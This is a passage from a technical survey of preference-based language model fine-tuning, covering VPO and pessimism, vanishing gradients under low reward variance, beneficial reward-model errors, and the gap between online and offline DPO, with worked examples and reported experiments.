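$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

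The normalizer cancels, and up to a constant the loss to minimize is

$$\text{DPO loss}\;-\;\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The added term is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses from the baseline, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer".

For example, suppose one policy gives the preferred response probability 0.5 and the rejected one 0.05, while another gives them 0.01 and 0.001 and puts the remaining 98.9% on responses that nobody judged. Both policies have odds of 10 to 1, so their DPO losses are identical. If the baseline always gives the preferred response, the added term favours the first policy by $3.9\,\alpha\beta$.

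Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same form at about the same time in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO). VPO fits the reward by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on the highest regularized value any policy can achieve under that reward. Adding a constant to all rewards would change this value but not the likelihood, so they require the average reward to be zero under a "calibration policy", which serves as the baseline. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, the penalty is forward KL. If it is the distribution of preferred answers in the data, VPO resembles an existing variant of DPO that keeps preferred answers from becoming less likely.

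For linear rewards and $\alpha=\sqrt n$, the regularized gap of VPO shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ when coverage is good. This guarantee is weaker than that of Zhu and colleagues in one respect, because its constants depend on how well the data cover the difference between the learned policy and the calibration policy, as well as on the coverage of the optimal policy. The extra quantity is unknown before training, and Cen and colleagues can bound it in advance only if the comparisons cover every feature direction.

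In simulated problems with 10 and 50 responses, averaged over 50 runs, VPO had a consistently smaller gap than plain maximum likelihood. Cen and colleagues also trained two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Flan-T5-XL on multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. Each training question gave three comparisons, pairing the correct answer with each wrong one, and the test set had 1,172 questions. VPO was more accurate than DPO and another preference method, IPO, on all three models. DPO's accuracy fell markedly after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady. Because test accuracy measures true success here, these results are direct evidence that VPO reduced overoptimization. They are weaker evidence for the theory, since the added term also trains the model to imitate the calibration policy, and imitation alone might explain the stability.

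### What pessimism needs in practice

The theorems assume a confidence set that contains the true reward. Zhu and colleagues can construct one because their features are fixed and the true reward is linear in them. In a real reward model, the features change during training, and the researchers acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. Cen and colleagues also say that confidence intervals are extremely difficult to construct for arbitrary neural networks.

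The newer losses avoid computing a confidence set, but $\alpha$ still determines how far the reward may depart from the best fit. If $\alpha$ is too small, the method is nearly DPO, and if it is too large, the policy mostly imitates the baseline. Cen and colleagues tuned their hyperparameters on a validation set and left a rule for choosing $\alpha$ without prior information to future work. Swapping the maximum and the minimum also relies on the objective being convex in the reward, but it isn't convex in a neural network's parameters. If labelers share a bias or the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, more data make the confidence set shrink around the wrong reward.

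Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model already supplies some pessimism. It discourages rare responses, but not in proportion to the uncertainty about them. Among 10,000 responses sampled from the reference model, one with probability 1 in 10,000 appears about once, and one with probability 1 in a million almost certainly doesn't appear. At beta = 0.1, always giving the first response incurs a KL penalty of 0.92 and always giving the second incurs 1.38, which is a small increase for a response with no data. Theorists later added chi-squared penalties for this reason, because they grow much faster as responses become rarer.

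## Reward variance and vanishing gradients (2023–2026)

The gradient formula for softmax policies implies that a policy receives almost no gradient on a prompt when its likely responses all earn about the same reward, even if the policy is far from optimal. Reward variance is the variance of the reward over responses sampled from the current policy for one prompt. When it is low, training is slow even if the reward is exactly right, so a reward model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how quickly it will improve a policy.

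### Why the gradient vanishes

Suppose a prompt has one right answer with reward 1 and one wrong answer with reward 0, and the policy gives the right answer with probability $p$. The reward variance is $p(1-p)$, and so is the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the right answer's logit. This gradient is about 0.001 at both $p=0.001$ and $p=0.999$, so a policy that is nearly always wrong gets the same gradient as one that is nearly always right. With SFT on the right answer, the gradient for the same logit is $1-p$, which is close to 1 when the policy is nearly always wrong.

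The link to variance holds for any network. Let $\nabla$ be the gradient with respect to all parameters and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward for the prompt. Then

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

Subtracting $\bar r$ changes nothing because $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ averages to zero, which follows from the probabilities always summing to 1. Let $L$ be the response length in tokens and $\gamma$ the largest factor by which the network can turn a small parameter change into a change in its next-token logits. Each token contributes at most $2\gamma$ to the length of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, so

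$$\|\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\|\le 2L\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_\pi|r-\bar r|\le 2L\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}_\pi(r),$$

where SD is the standard deviation, the square root of the reward variance.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, identified this obstacle and proved, for rewards between −1 and 1, that

$$\|\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\|\le 6L\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}_\pi(r)^{2/3}.$$

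Their proof splits the responses into two groups. Responses with rewards within $c$ of the average contribute at most $2L\gamma c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the others have total probability at most $\mathrm{SD}^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4L\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}^2/c^2$. Choosing $c=\mathrm{SD}^{2/3}$ gives the result. The shorter argument above gives a tighter bound, but both lead to the same conclusion.

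Earlier work had shown that gradients vanish when a softmax policy almost always gives the same response. Language models rarely do that, but they may give thousands of different responses that all earn the same low reward. The bound also covers this case. Razin and colleagues extend the bound to PPO, whose gradient equals the gradient of expected reward at the start of each iteration and then differs from it only to the extent that the policy has changed.

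### Why the KL term doesn't help at the start

With a KL penalty, the gradient for one prompt becomes

$$\nabla J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi\right].$$

Training usually starts at the reference policy, where the log-ratio is zero for every response. The KL penalty therefore contributes no gradient at the start, whatever the value of beta. Once the policy moves, the penalty's gradient pulls it back toward the reference, where the reward variance was low. This is consistent with the geometric convergence that a KL penalty gives plain gradient ascent, because the guaranteed rate is negligible for a language model.

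### The benchmark and controlled experiments

Razin and colleagues looked for this problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, the rewards for many prompts were low on average and almost identical between outputs. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the task is to answer questions about a text, but the pretrained model often continued the text instead, so nearly all its outputs received low rewards.

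As the bound suggests, PPO changed the reward least on prompts whose rewards varied little at the start. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and its change in reward was 0.48 for PPO but only 0.05 for SFT. PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, while SFT followed by PPO reached 0.54. Learning rates 10 to 1,000 times larger, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses all gave lower training rewards than the default settings.

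A larger learning rate fails because it scales the gradients of all prompts equally, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute a negligible share. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, has the same problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch. Entropy bonuses and higher temperatures produce a gradient, but it is unlikely to point toward better answers because there are so many possible texts.

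A little SFT was enough to help. On NarrativeQA, after SFT on 1% of the labelled inputs for 40% of the usual steps, PPO reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. SFT also raises reward directly, so this figure alone doesn't show that SFT helps by restoring gradients. Better evidence is that PPO itself raised reward by roughly 5 to 18 times as much after SFT, and that far fewer prompts had low reward variance.

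Poor exploration might also explain the benchmark results, since PPO estimates its gradient from samples and may never see a good answer. Razin and colleagues therefore ran experiments on classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They pretrained three small networks, two on images and one on text, to give several randomly chosen labels for each input, then rewarded a single label. When that label was not among those from pretraining, reward maximization did not reach a high reward in a reasonable time, but SFT quickly did. This also happened when the initial average reward was fairly high.

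For linear models, they prove that the time until the right label becomes the most likely one is at least of order $1/\mathrm{SD}^2$ for reward maximization and at most of order $\log(1/\mathrm{SD})$ for SFT. If the initial standard deviation (SD) is 0.01, these bounds are 10,000 and 4.6, ignoring constants. The language models in the study were small and none of the rewards came from human feedback, so the severity of the problem in RLHF remained unclear.

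### Accuracy and training speed

People usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, but reward variance depends on exactly that. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low variance delays improvement however accurate the reward model is. They assume exact gradients, very small steps and a start at the reference policy, and they include the KL penalty. The time needed to raise the expected true reward by a fixed amount is then at least of order

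$$\Big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is that of the proxy. The constant depends on beta, the response length, the network and the size of the improvement. A small initial gradient would not prove this by itself, because the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. The proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well.

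The exponent makes this lower bound on training time conservative. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the guaranteed minimum time is only ten times longer, whereas in the linear models of the 2023 study it is a thousand times longer. Because the theorem gives only a lower bound, high variance doesn't ensure fast training.

For policies with a separate logit for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The accurate model ranks all likely responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate one scores a single good response much higher than the rest. If that response is the best of $K$ and the model ranks all the others in reverse, it orders only $K-1$ of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs correctly, an accuracy of $2/K$. The time to improve is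 then at most on the order of the inverse of the good response's initial probability. The inaccurate model in this proof is hand-picked, so the theorem isn't evidence that errors usually help.

Which reward model works better also depends on the initial policy. Suppose two reward models each single out a different good response. A policy that sometimes gives the first response and almost never gives the second will learn quickly with the first model and very slowly with the second. The reverse can be true for another policy, even if both policies start with the same expected true reward. For best-of-n sampling, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the method uses only the order of the scores.

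### A worked example

The narrow reward model in this table ranks all three responses correctly by tiny margins. The wide one ranks B and C in the wrong order but separates A clearly from both.

| Response | Initial probability | True reward | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.520 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.502 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.1 |
| **Accuracy** | | 100% | 100% | 67% |
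| **Reward variance** | | 0.146 | 0.00006 | 0.146 |

The narrow model's score is 0.5 plus 0.02 times the true reward. Without a KL penalty, its gradients are 50 times smaller than those of the true reward, so the policy follows the same path 50 times more slowly. The wide model differs from the true reward only in swapping the rewards of B and C. Because B and C start out equally likely, the probability of A rises exactly as fast as under the true reward. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, raising that probability from 20% to 90% takes about 140 steps with the wide model and about 7,000 with the narrow one.

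With a KL penalty, the narrow model also leads to a worse optimum. At beta = 0.1, the regularized optimum gives A a probability of 23% under the narrow model and over 99.9% under the wide one.

### Experiments with learned reward models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxy models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of responses from the initial policy and from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth proxy by shrinking the margins of the true reward without changing its rankings. The table gives four of the rewards, normalized to a common scale.

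| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward with shrunken margins | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled response's reward with the average reward of the others. Training on the true reward with shrunken margins led to much slower improvement than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from proxies leveled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

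The proxy's initial variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain. These figures come from a handful of rewards, one of them built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation may not be typical. Still, policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy.

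In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The best reward model varied with the language model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every initial policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest gains in true reward.

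### Rescaling rewards and normalizing advantages

An obvious objection is that anyone can raise the variance by multiplying the rewards by a constant $c>1$. With a KL penalty, however, this also changes the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c\,r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=c\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right).$$

Multiplying rewards by $c$ is therefore the same as dividing beta by $c$ and multiplying the learning rate by $c$. In the worked example, multiplying the narrow model's scores by 50 at beta = 0.1 makes up for its small margins but lowers the effective beta to 0.002 on its original scale. Multiplying beta by 50 as well would preserve the original optimum, but the only effect would then be a larger learning rate, which Adam largely cancels.

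Razin and colleagues add that rescaling amplifies the noise in sampled gradients along with the signal, and that it didn't change their results in preliminary experiments. They leave open whether subtler rescaling would help, especially with more samples per prompt, and they suggest training reward models to produce wider margins.

Normalizing advantages is more promising because it treats each prompt separately. An advantage is a response's reward minus the average, and GRPO in its original form also divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards in the sampled group. With exact averages, this removes the difference between the narrow model and the true reward in the example. But the division usually leaves the KL term alone, so the update for a prompt with standard deviation $\sigma$ is

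$$\frac1\sigma\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac1\sigma\Big(\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\sigma\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big).$$

With normalized advantages, the effective penalty weight is $\beta\sigma$, which varies between prompts and changes during training. For a pass/fail prompt on which the reference succeeds 1% of the time, with $\beta = 0.5$, the regularized optimum succeeds 7% of the time, but training with normalized advantages settles at 38%. The exact optimum for the stated $\beta$ is therefore no longer the target of training. The penalty is weakest where rewards barely differ, and those differences may be only errors in the reward model.

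Normalization also can't produce a gradient from a group of samples that all receive the same reward. If a policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 99% of groups of eight responses contain only failures, and every advantage in them is zero. When a group does contain one success, its standard deviation is 0.33, about ten times the policy's true value of 0.03, so dividing by it amplifies the gradient far less than dividing by the true value, as the exact formula does.

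### Errors that speed up training

Training can be slow because reward variance is low at the start. Variance can also collapse later, when the policy settles on mediocre responses, but some reward errors prevent this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on the growth of true reward. Its theory covers a single prompt, logits that are linear in fixed features, and exact gradients without a KL penalty.

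| Error in the proxy reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful | The policy may converge to the bad response |
| A bad but likely response gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy may stall on it |
| A wrong score is below the policy's initial average | Usually benign | The response generally loses probability anyway |
| A very unlikely response gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time | Its effect on the gradient is proportional to its probability |
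| A mediocre but likely response gets a low score | Can be beneficial | The policy moves directly toward better responses |

The result in the fourth row holds only for a limited training time. In the theorem, the probability below which a response counts as "very unlikely" shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so a rare response with an inflated score may eventually matter.

The last row is based on comparing training on the true reward with training on a proxy that scores a mediocre response lowest. Suppose the best response has probability 0.01 and reward 1, the mediocre one has probability 0.59 and reward 0.8, and bad ones share the remaining 0.4 and have reward −1. Under the true reward, the initial gradient for the mediocre response's logit is 46 times that for the best one's. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre response first, much as in the slow three-action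 run of Mei and colleagues. Once it gives that response 99.9% of the time and the best one otherwise, the reward variance is only 0.00004.

Lowering the mediocre response's score to −1 avoids this detour. It also reduces the initial variance from 0.78 to 0.04 so, as Shang and colleagues point out, the reward with less initial variance can be the faster one. Initial variance alone therefore isn't enough to rank reward models.

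If the best response starts with probability $q$, they prove that reaching a near-maximal true reward takes time at least on the order of $q^{-14/13}$ with the true reward and at most on the order of $q^{-1}$ with the altered proxy. The proven ratio between these times grows without limit as $q$ shrinks, but slowly. It is about 3 when $q$ is one in a million, ignoring constants. The result assumes that learning about one response has no direct effect on the logits of others. If the mediocre and best responses have similar features, raising one can raise the other, and rewarding the mediocre response may even be necessary.

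Shang and colleagues used the classification to define harm-aware accuracy, a measure for evaluating reward models. Ordinary accuracy counts every misranked pair as an error. Harm-aware accuracy does not count a misranking if the worse response scores below the current policy's average, since training is then unlikely to favour that response. A second version also gives more weight to responses the policy is likely to produce.

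They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the measures with the resulting gains in true reward, as scored by ArmoRM. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting by probability didn't help consistently. The measure therefore improves on a weak predictor but is not yet a reliable way to choose a reward model.

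The theory is also relevant to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

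In some cases, however, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. If a policy almost never follows both instructions, the all-or-nothing reward has almost no variance. For such cases, Shang and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues, who got better results by starting with partial credit and switching to the stricter reward later.

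## Why online data can beat offline data (2024–2025)

DPO only rewrites the reward in terms of the optimal policy, so in theory it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning against a reward model. Yet methods that train on fresh samples from the model usually beat methods that learn only from a fixed set of comparisons, even when no person labels the new samples. Theorists have offered two main explanations. One is that DPO's loss doesn't control what the policy does outside the data, and the other is that a reward function is often easier to learn than a policy.

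The rival to DPO here is two-stage RLHF, the usual pipeline of a reward model followed by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

### What DPO's loss leaves open

DPO is equivalent to two-stage RLHF if its implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is correct on every possible response, up to a constant for each prompt. At best, training can ensure that the implied reward is accurate on average over responses like those in the data. Song and colleagues use this gap to build a counterexample. Suppose the reference model produces only responses A and B, so that a third response, C, never appears in a comparison, and let $\beta = 0.1$.

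| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Regularized optimum | Drifted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.534 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.072 |
| C | unknown | 0 | 0 | 0.393 |

The drifted policy multiplies the optimal probabilities of A and B by $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$ and gives the rest to C. The drifted and optimal policies have the same odds of A to B, so both minimize DPO's loss. But the drifted policy has an infinite KL divergence from the reference, so its regularized objective is minus infinity.

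Learning the rewards of A and B more accurately doesn't rule this out. The drifted policy's implied rewards are already within 0.05 of the true rewards on both. Reducing that error to 0.01 would cut C's share to about 10%, but the divergence would still be infinite. Song and colleagues prove the same for IPO, which uses a squared loss, even when the policy exactly minimizes the expected loss.

The problem remains even if the reference produces C once in a million responses. C would be missing from 98% of datasets with 10,000 comparisons. The drifted policy's KL penalty would be finite, at about 0.50, but more than twice the reward for A.

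*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) states that DPO has no theoretical guarantee relating a lower loss to higher expected reward. Song and colleagues prove one, but it requires coverage of every response. If the mean squared error of the implied reward on the reference's responses is $\varepsilon$, the regularized gap is at most of order $C\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the all-policy concentrability.

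### Why a bounded reward model needs less coverage

Two-stage RLHF could fail in the same way if the reward model gave C an unlimited score. Song and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the reward model's scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, which developers usually ensure by clipping or normalizing them. The regularized optimum for such a reward gives each response at most $e^{2B/\beta}$ times its reference probability, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most $2B/\beta$. KL-ball coverage at that radius can therefore replace all-policy concentrability in the bound. DPO's implied reward has no such cap and grows without limit as the policy moves toward responses that the reference almost never gives.

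Suppose again that the reference gives C a probability of one in a million. A reward model with $B=1$ scores A and B correctly but gives C the highest possible score. At beta = 0.1, two-stage RLHF gives C a probability of 0.5%, compared with 39% for the drifted DPO policy. But at beta = 0.05 it gives C 95%, so two-stage RLHF limits the effect of this scoring error only when the KL penalty is strong enough.

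The theorem doesn't capture the advantage at beta = 0.1, because the KL ball's radius is 20 nats and a policy that always answers C is only 13.8 nats from the reference. KL-ball coverage and all-policy concentrability are both one million, so the two guarantees are equally weak. The theorem separates the methods most clearly when the reference gives some responses zero probability. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage isn't enough for two-stage RLHF without explicit pessimism.

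Whether moving probability outside the data is harmful depends on how well the model generalizes. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, Song and colleagues collected comparisons among only 50 of them, leaving out the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of preferred responses in the data and raised that of the unseen best response. This may explain why DPO often makes both preferred and rejected responses less likely. In a second simulation, responses had no shared features, so the data gave no information about the unseen half. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although their rewards could be arbitrarily bad.

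### HyPO: DPO with fresh samples for the penalty

If the problem is uncontrolled drift, an explicit penalty on drift should help. Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) minimizes

$$\text{DPO loss}\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

The method estimates the added term from the current policy's own responses, which need no labels or reward model. A version with a hard limit on the KL divergence provably needs only KL-ball coverage, like two-stage RLHF.

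The experiments tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize, with two Pythia models. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The fall in KL is large compared with the variation between runs. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation was about 2.5 points for each method. When training continued for five epochs, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference than DPO did.

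The evidence from general chat is weaker. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations, the original model scored 8.10, HyPO 8.09 and DPO 7.75. But HyPO also had a length penalty in these runs, so the KL term may not explain all of its advantage over DPO. Sampling also made training slower, with an epoch taking 18 hours for HyPO and 3 for DPO.

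These results support the view that drift hurts DPO. But Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rate on summaries is still below published results for PPO. They suggest that a separate reward model may also generalize better.

### When the advantage disappears or reverses

Some theoretical comparisons favour DPO. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study rewards that are linear in $d_R$ features and policies whose logits are linear in $d_P$ features. They measure the shortfall in plain expected reward. Leaving out coverage factors and a bias from the KL penalty, the error from $n$ comparisons is of order

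$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for two-stage RLHF},\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

With 100 features of each kind and beta = 0.1, these are 0.32 and 1 for 1,000 comparisons, and 0.01 and 0.001 for 1,000,000. DPO therefore seems to do better when data are plentiful.

That crossover is misleading when both methods use the same features. DPO's parameters are then the reward parameters divided by beta and shifted by a constant vector, so both methods solve the same logistic regression and produce the same policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) also note in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that sample complexity doesn't differ in this linear case. The dependence on the number of features is more informative. With the beta that Nika and colleagues recommend, DPO's error is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, so two-stage RLHF has the advantage when the reward needs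 fewer features than the policy.

Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that no linear function fits exactly. Two-stage RLHF then has an extra error term that more data can't remove. DPO also has an extra term, but it shrinks if beta falls as the data grow, provided the KL divergence between the best available policy and the regularized optimum stays bounded. By the gap identity, beta times that divergence is the best available policy's regularized gap, so the boundedness condition already assumes that this gap vanishes with beta.

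Shi and colleagues assume infinite data and exact optimization, so that only the limits of the two model classes affect the comparison. They compare the resulting policies by the value of the regularized objective under the true reward.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimum** | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
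| **Policy class is too limited** | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

The top-right result holds because a bad reward model misleads the policy, while DPO doesn't use a reward model. The bottom-left result is less obvious. Suppose a prompt has a plain answer (reward 0, reference probability 50%), a clumsy one (−0.4, 45%) and a brilliant one (5, 5%). The policy network can't distinguish the clumsy answer from the brilliant one, so it must multiply both probabilities by the same factor. Their average reward, weighted by reference probability, is 0.14, so at beta = 0.1 two-stage RLHF raises their combined probability from 50% to 80%.

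DPO averages preferences instead of rewards. People prefer the clumsy answer to the plain one 40% of the time and the brilliant answer to the plain one 99% of the time, which averages to 46% over the data. DPO therefore treats the two answers as slightly worse than the plain one and cuts their combined probability to 17%. The regularized objective is 0.093 for two-stage RLHF and almost zero for DPO.

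New comparisons sampled from the policy don't help in this example, because every available policy gives nine clumsy answers for every brilliant one. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail to close the gap even with a sampling rule designed to imitate the regularized objective. If the reward and policy classes are both too limited but equivalent to each other, two-stage RLHF and offline DPO give equally good policies, and online DPO can beat both.

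Experiments on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) tested these predictions. Freezing half of the policy's layers favoured two-stage RLHF, and weakening the reward model favoured online DPO. The experiments are small, but they show that online doesn't always beat offline.

### Is checking easier to learn than generating?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, start from a case in which online training should give no benefit, where the reward class consists exactly of the rewards that the available policies imply. They prove that two-stage RLHF then returns the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, for any number of comparisons and any coverage. The proof assumes exact optimization and an entropy bonus in place of the reference policy. With a reference policy, the result also requires the policy class to contain the DPO solution.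 The result doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because they bound the reward model's scores but not DPO's implied rewards, which makes the two reward classes different.

The data-processing inequality supports the same conclusion. A reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than its training data, and sampling from the policy adds none. This argument doesn't apply when people label the new samples. For that setting, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for every offline learner whose responses come only from the base policy, and reports an exponential separation from online learning.

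Swamy and colleagues propose that online training helps even without new labels because checking an answer is often simpler than generating one. In a maze, a reward function only has to recognize paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction at every cell. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, training the reward model finds a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then finds the more complicated policy. Together, the two stages search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The hypothesis depends on this bias toward simplicity, because standard counting arguments give the same sample complexity for learning rewards and policies when the two classes are equally large.

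The token-by-token form of the optimum shows where the extra complexity comes from. A reward model only has to score the finished response, while a policy has to encode, at every token, the soft value of the possible continuations. That value depends on both the reward and the reference policy's probabilities.

Shi and colleagues prove that this can matter for two-token responses. If the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, a reward model can reach a mean squared error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ for large $n$. With $k=10$ and $d=1{,}000$, the second quantity is about 14 times the first, ignoring constants. However, achieving the smaller error requires an estimator that directly limits the number of features, which is computationally hard in general. For the efficient alternative, they prove only that the error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log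 d/n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ at the sample sizes where DPO's lower bound applies.

### Testing the rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues compared online and offline training on TL;DR with Pythia models. To rule out differences between optimizers, they used DPO for both. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original comparisons, and used the best and worst as a new pair. The reward model and the policy started from the same checkpoint. Online DPO did clearly better, and training offline DPO for twice as long didn't close the gap.

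One rival explanation is that extra samples make optimization easier, even if they contain no new information. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts, but the win rate barely changed. This is good evidence that more data alone doesn't help, though samples from a different policy still might.

Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. One test replaced the human comparisons with pairs sampled only from the supervised fine-tuned model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO starting from that model then only matched offline DPO. But online training still helped when it started from the offline DPO policy and sampled from it, so varied data can't be the whole explanation. Coverage could explain this result just as well as the generation–verification hypothesis, because the gain appeared only when the samples came from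 a policy that the original data didn't represent.

Swamy and colleagues also argue that DPO's poor control of the KL divergence does not fully explain the gap between online and offline methods. They note that part of the gap remains in HyPO's results, where a reverse KL penalty is added to DPO, and that their own online and offline runs used the same kind of regularization. Poor KL control could still be a partial cause.

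Reward models might instead generalize better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues found that even on held-out comparisons from the same distribution, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than a policy trained as a reward model did, and DPO's implied reward did worst. The ranking was the same in best-of-$n$ sampling as $n$ grew. So reward models do generalize better, but this seems to follow from their advantage on familiar data. That advantage fits the view that a reward is easier to learn than a policy. Swamy and colleagues also found that reward models much smaller than the policy worked about as well in best-of-$n$ sampling as models of the policy's size, which fits the same view.

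The hypothesis also predicts that online training stops helping when generating a response is no harder than checking it. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and the online gain shrank to at most about one percentage point. The result agrees with the prediction, but there are also far fewer possible two-word summaries, so a fixed dataset covers them better. The experiment can't separate this explanation for the smaller gain from the hypothesis.

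In a second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. A reward model would in effect have to memorize the human summaries to compute it, so checking is as hard as generating. Online training did not improve the policy, but another epoch of offline DPO improved it slightly, so the policy still had room to improve. This is evidence against the idea that sampling from the current policy is enough by itself. It is weaker evidence that online training helps because checking is easier than generating, since a reward model that can't learn the reward would give poor guidance under almost any explanation.

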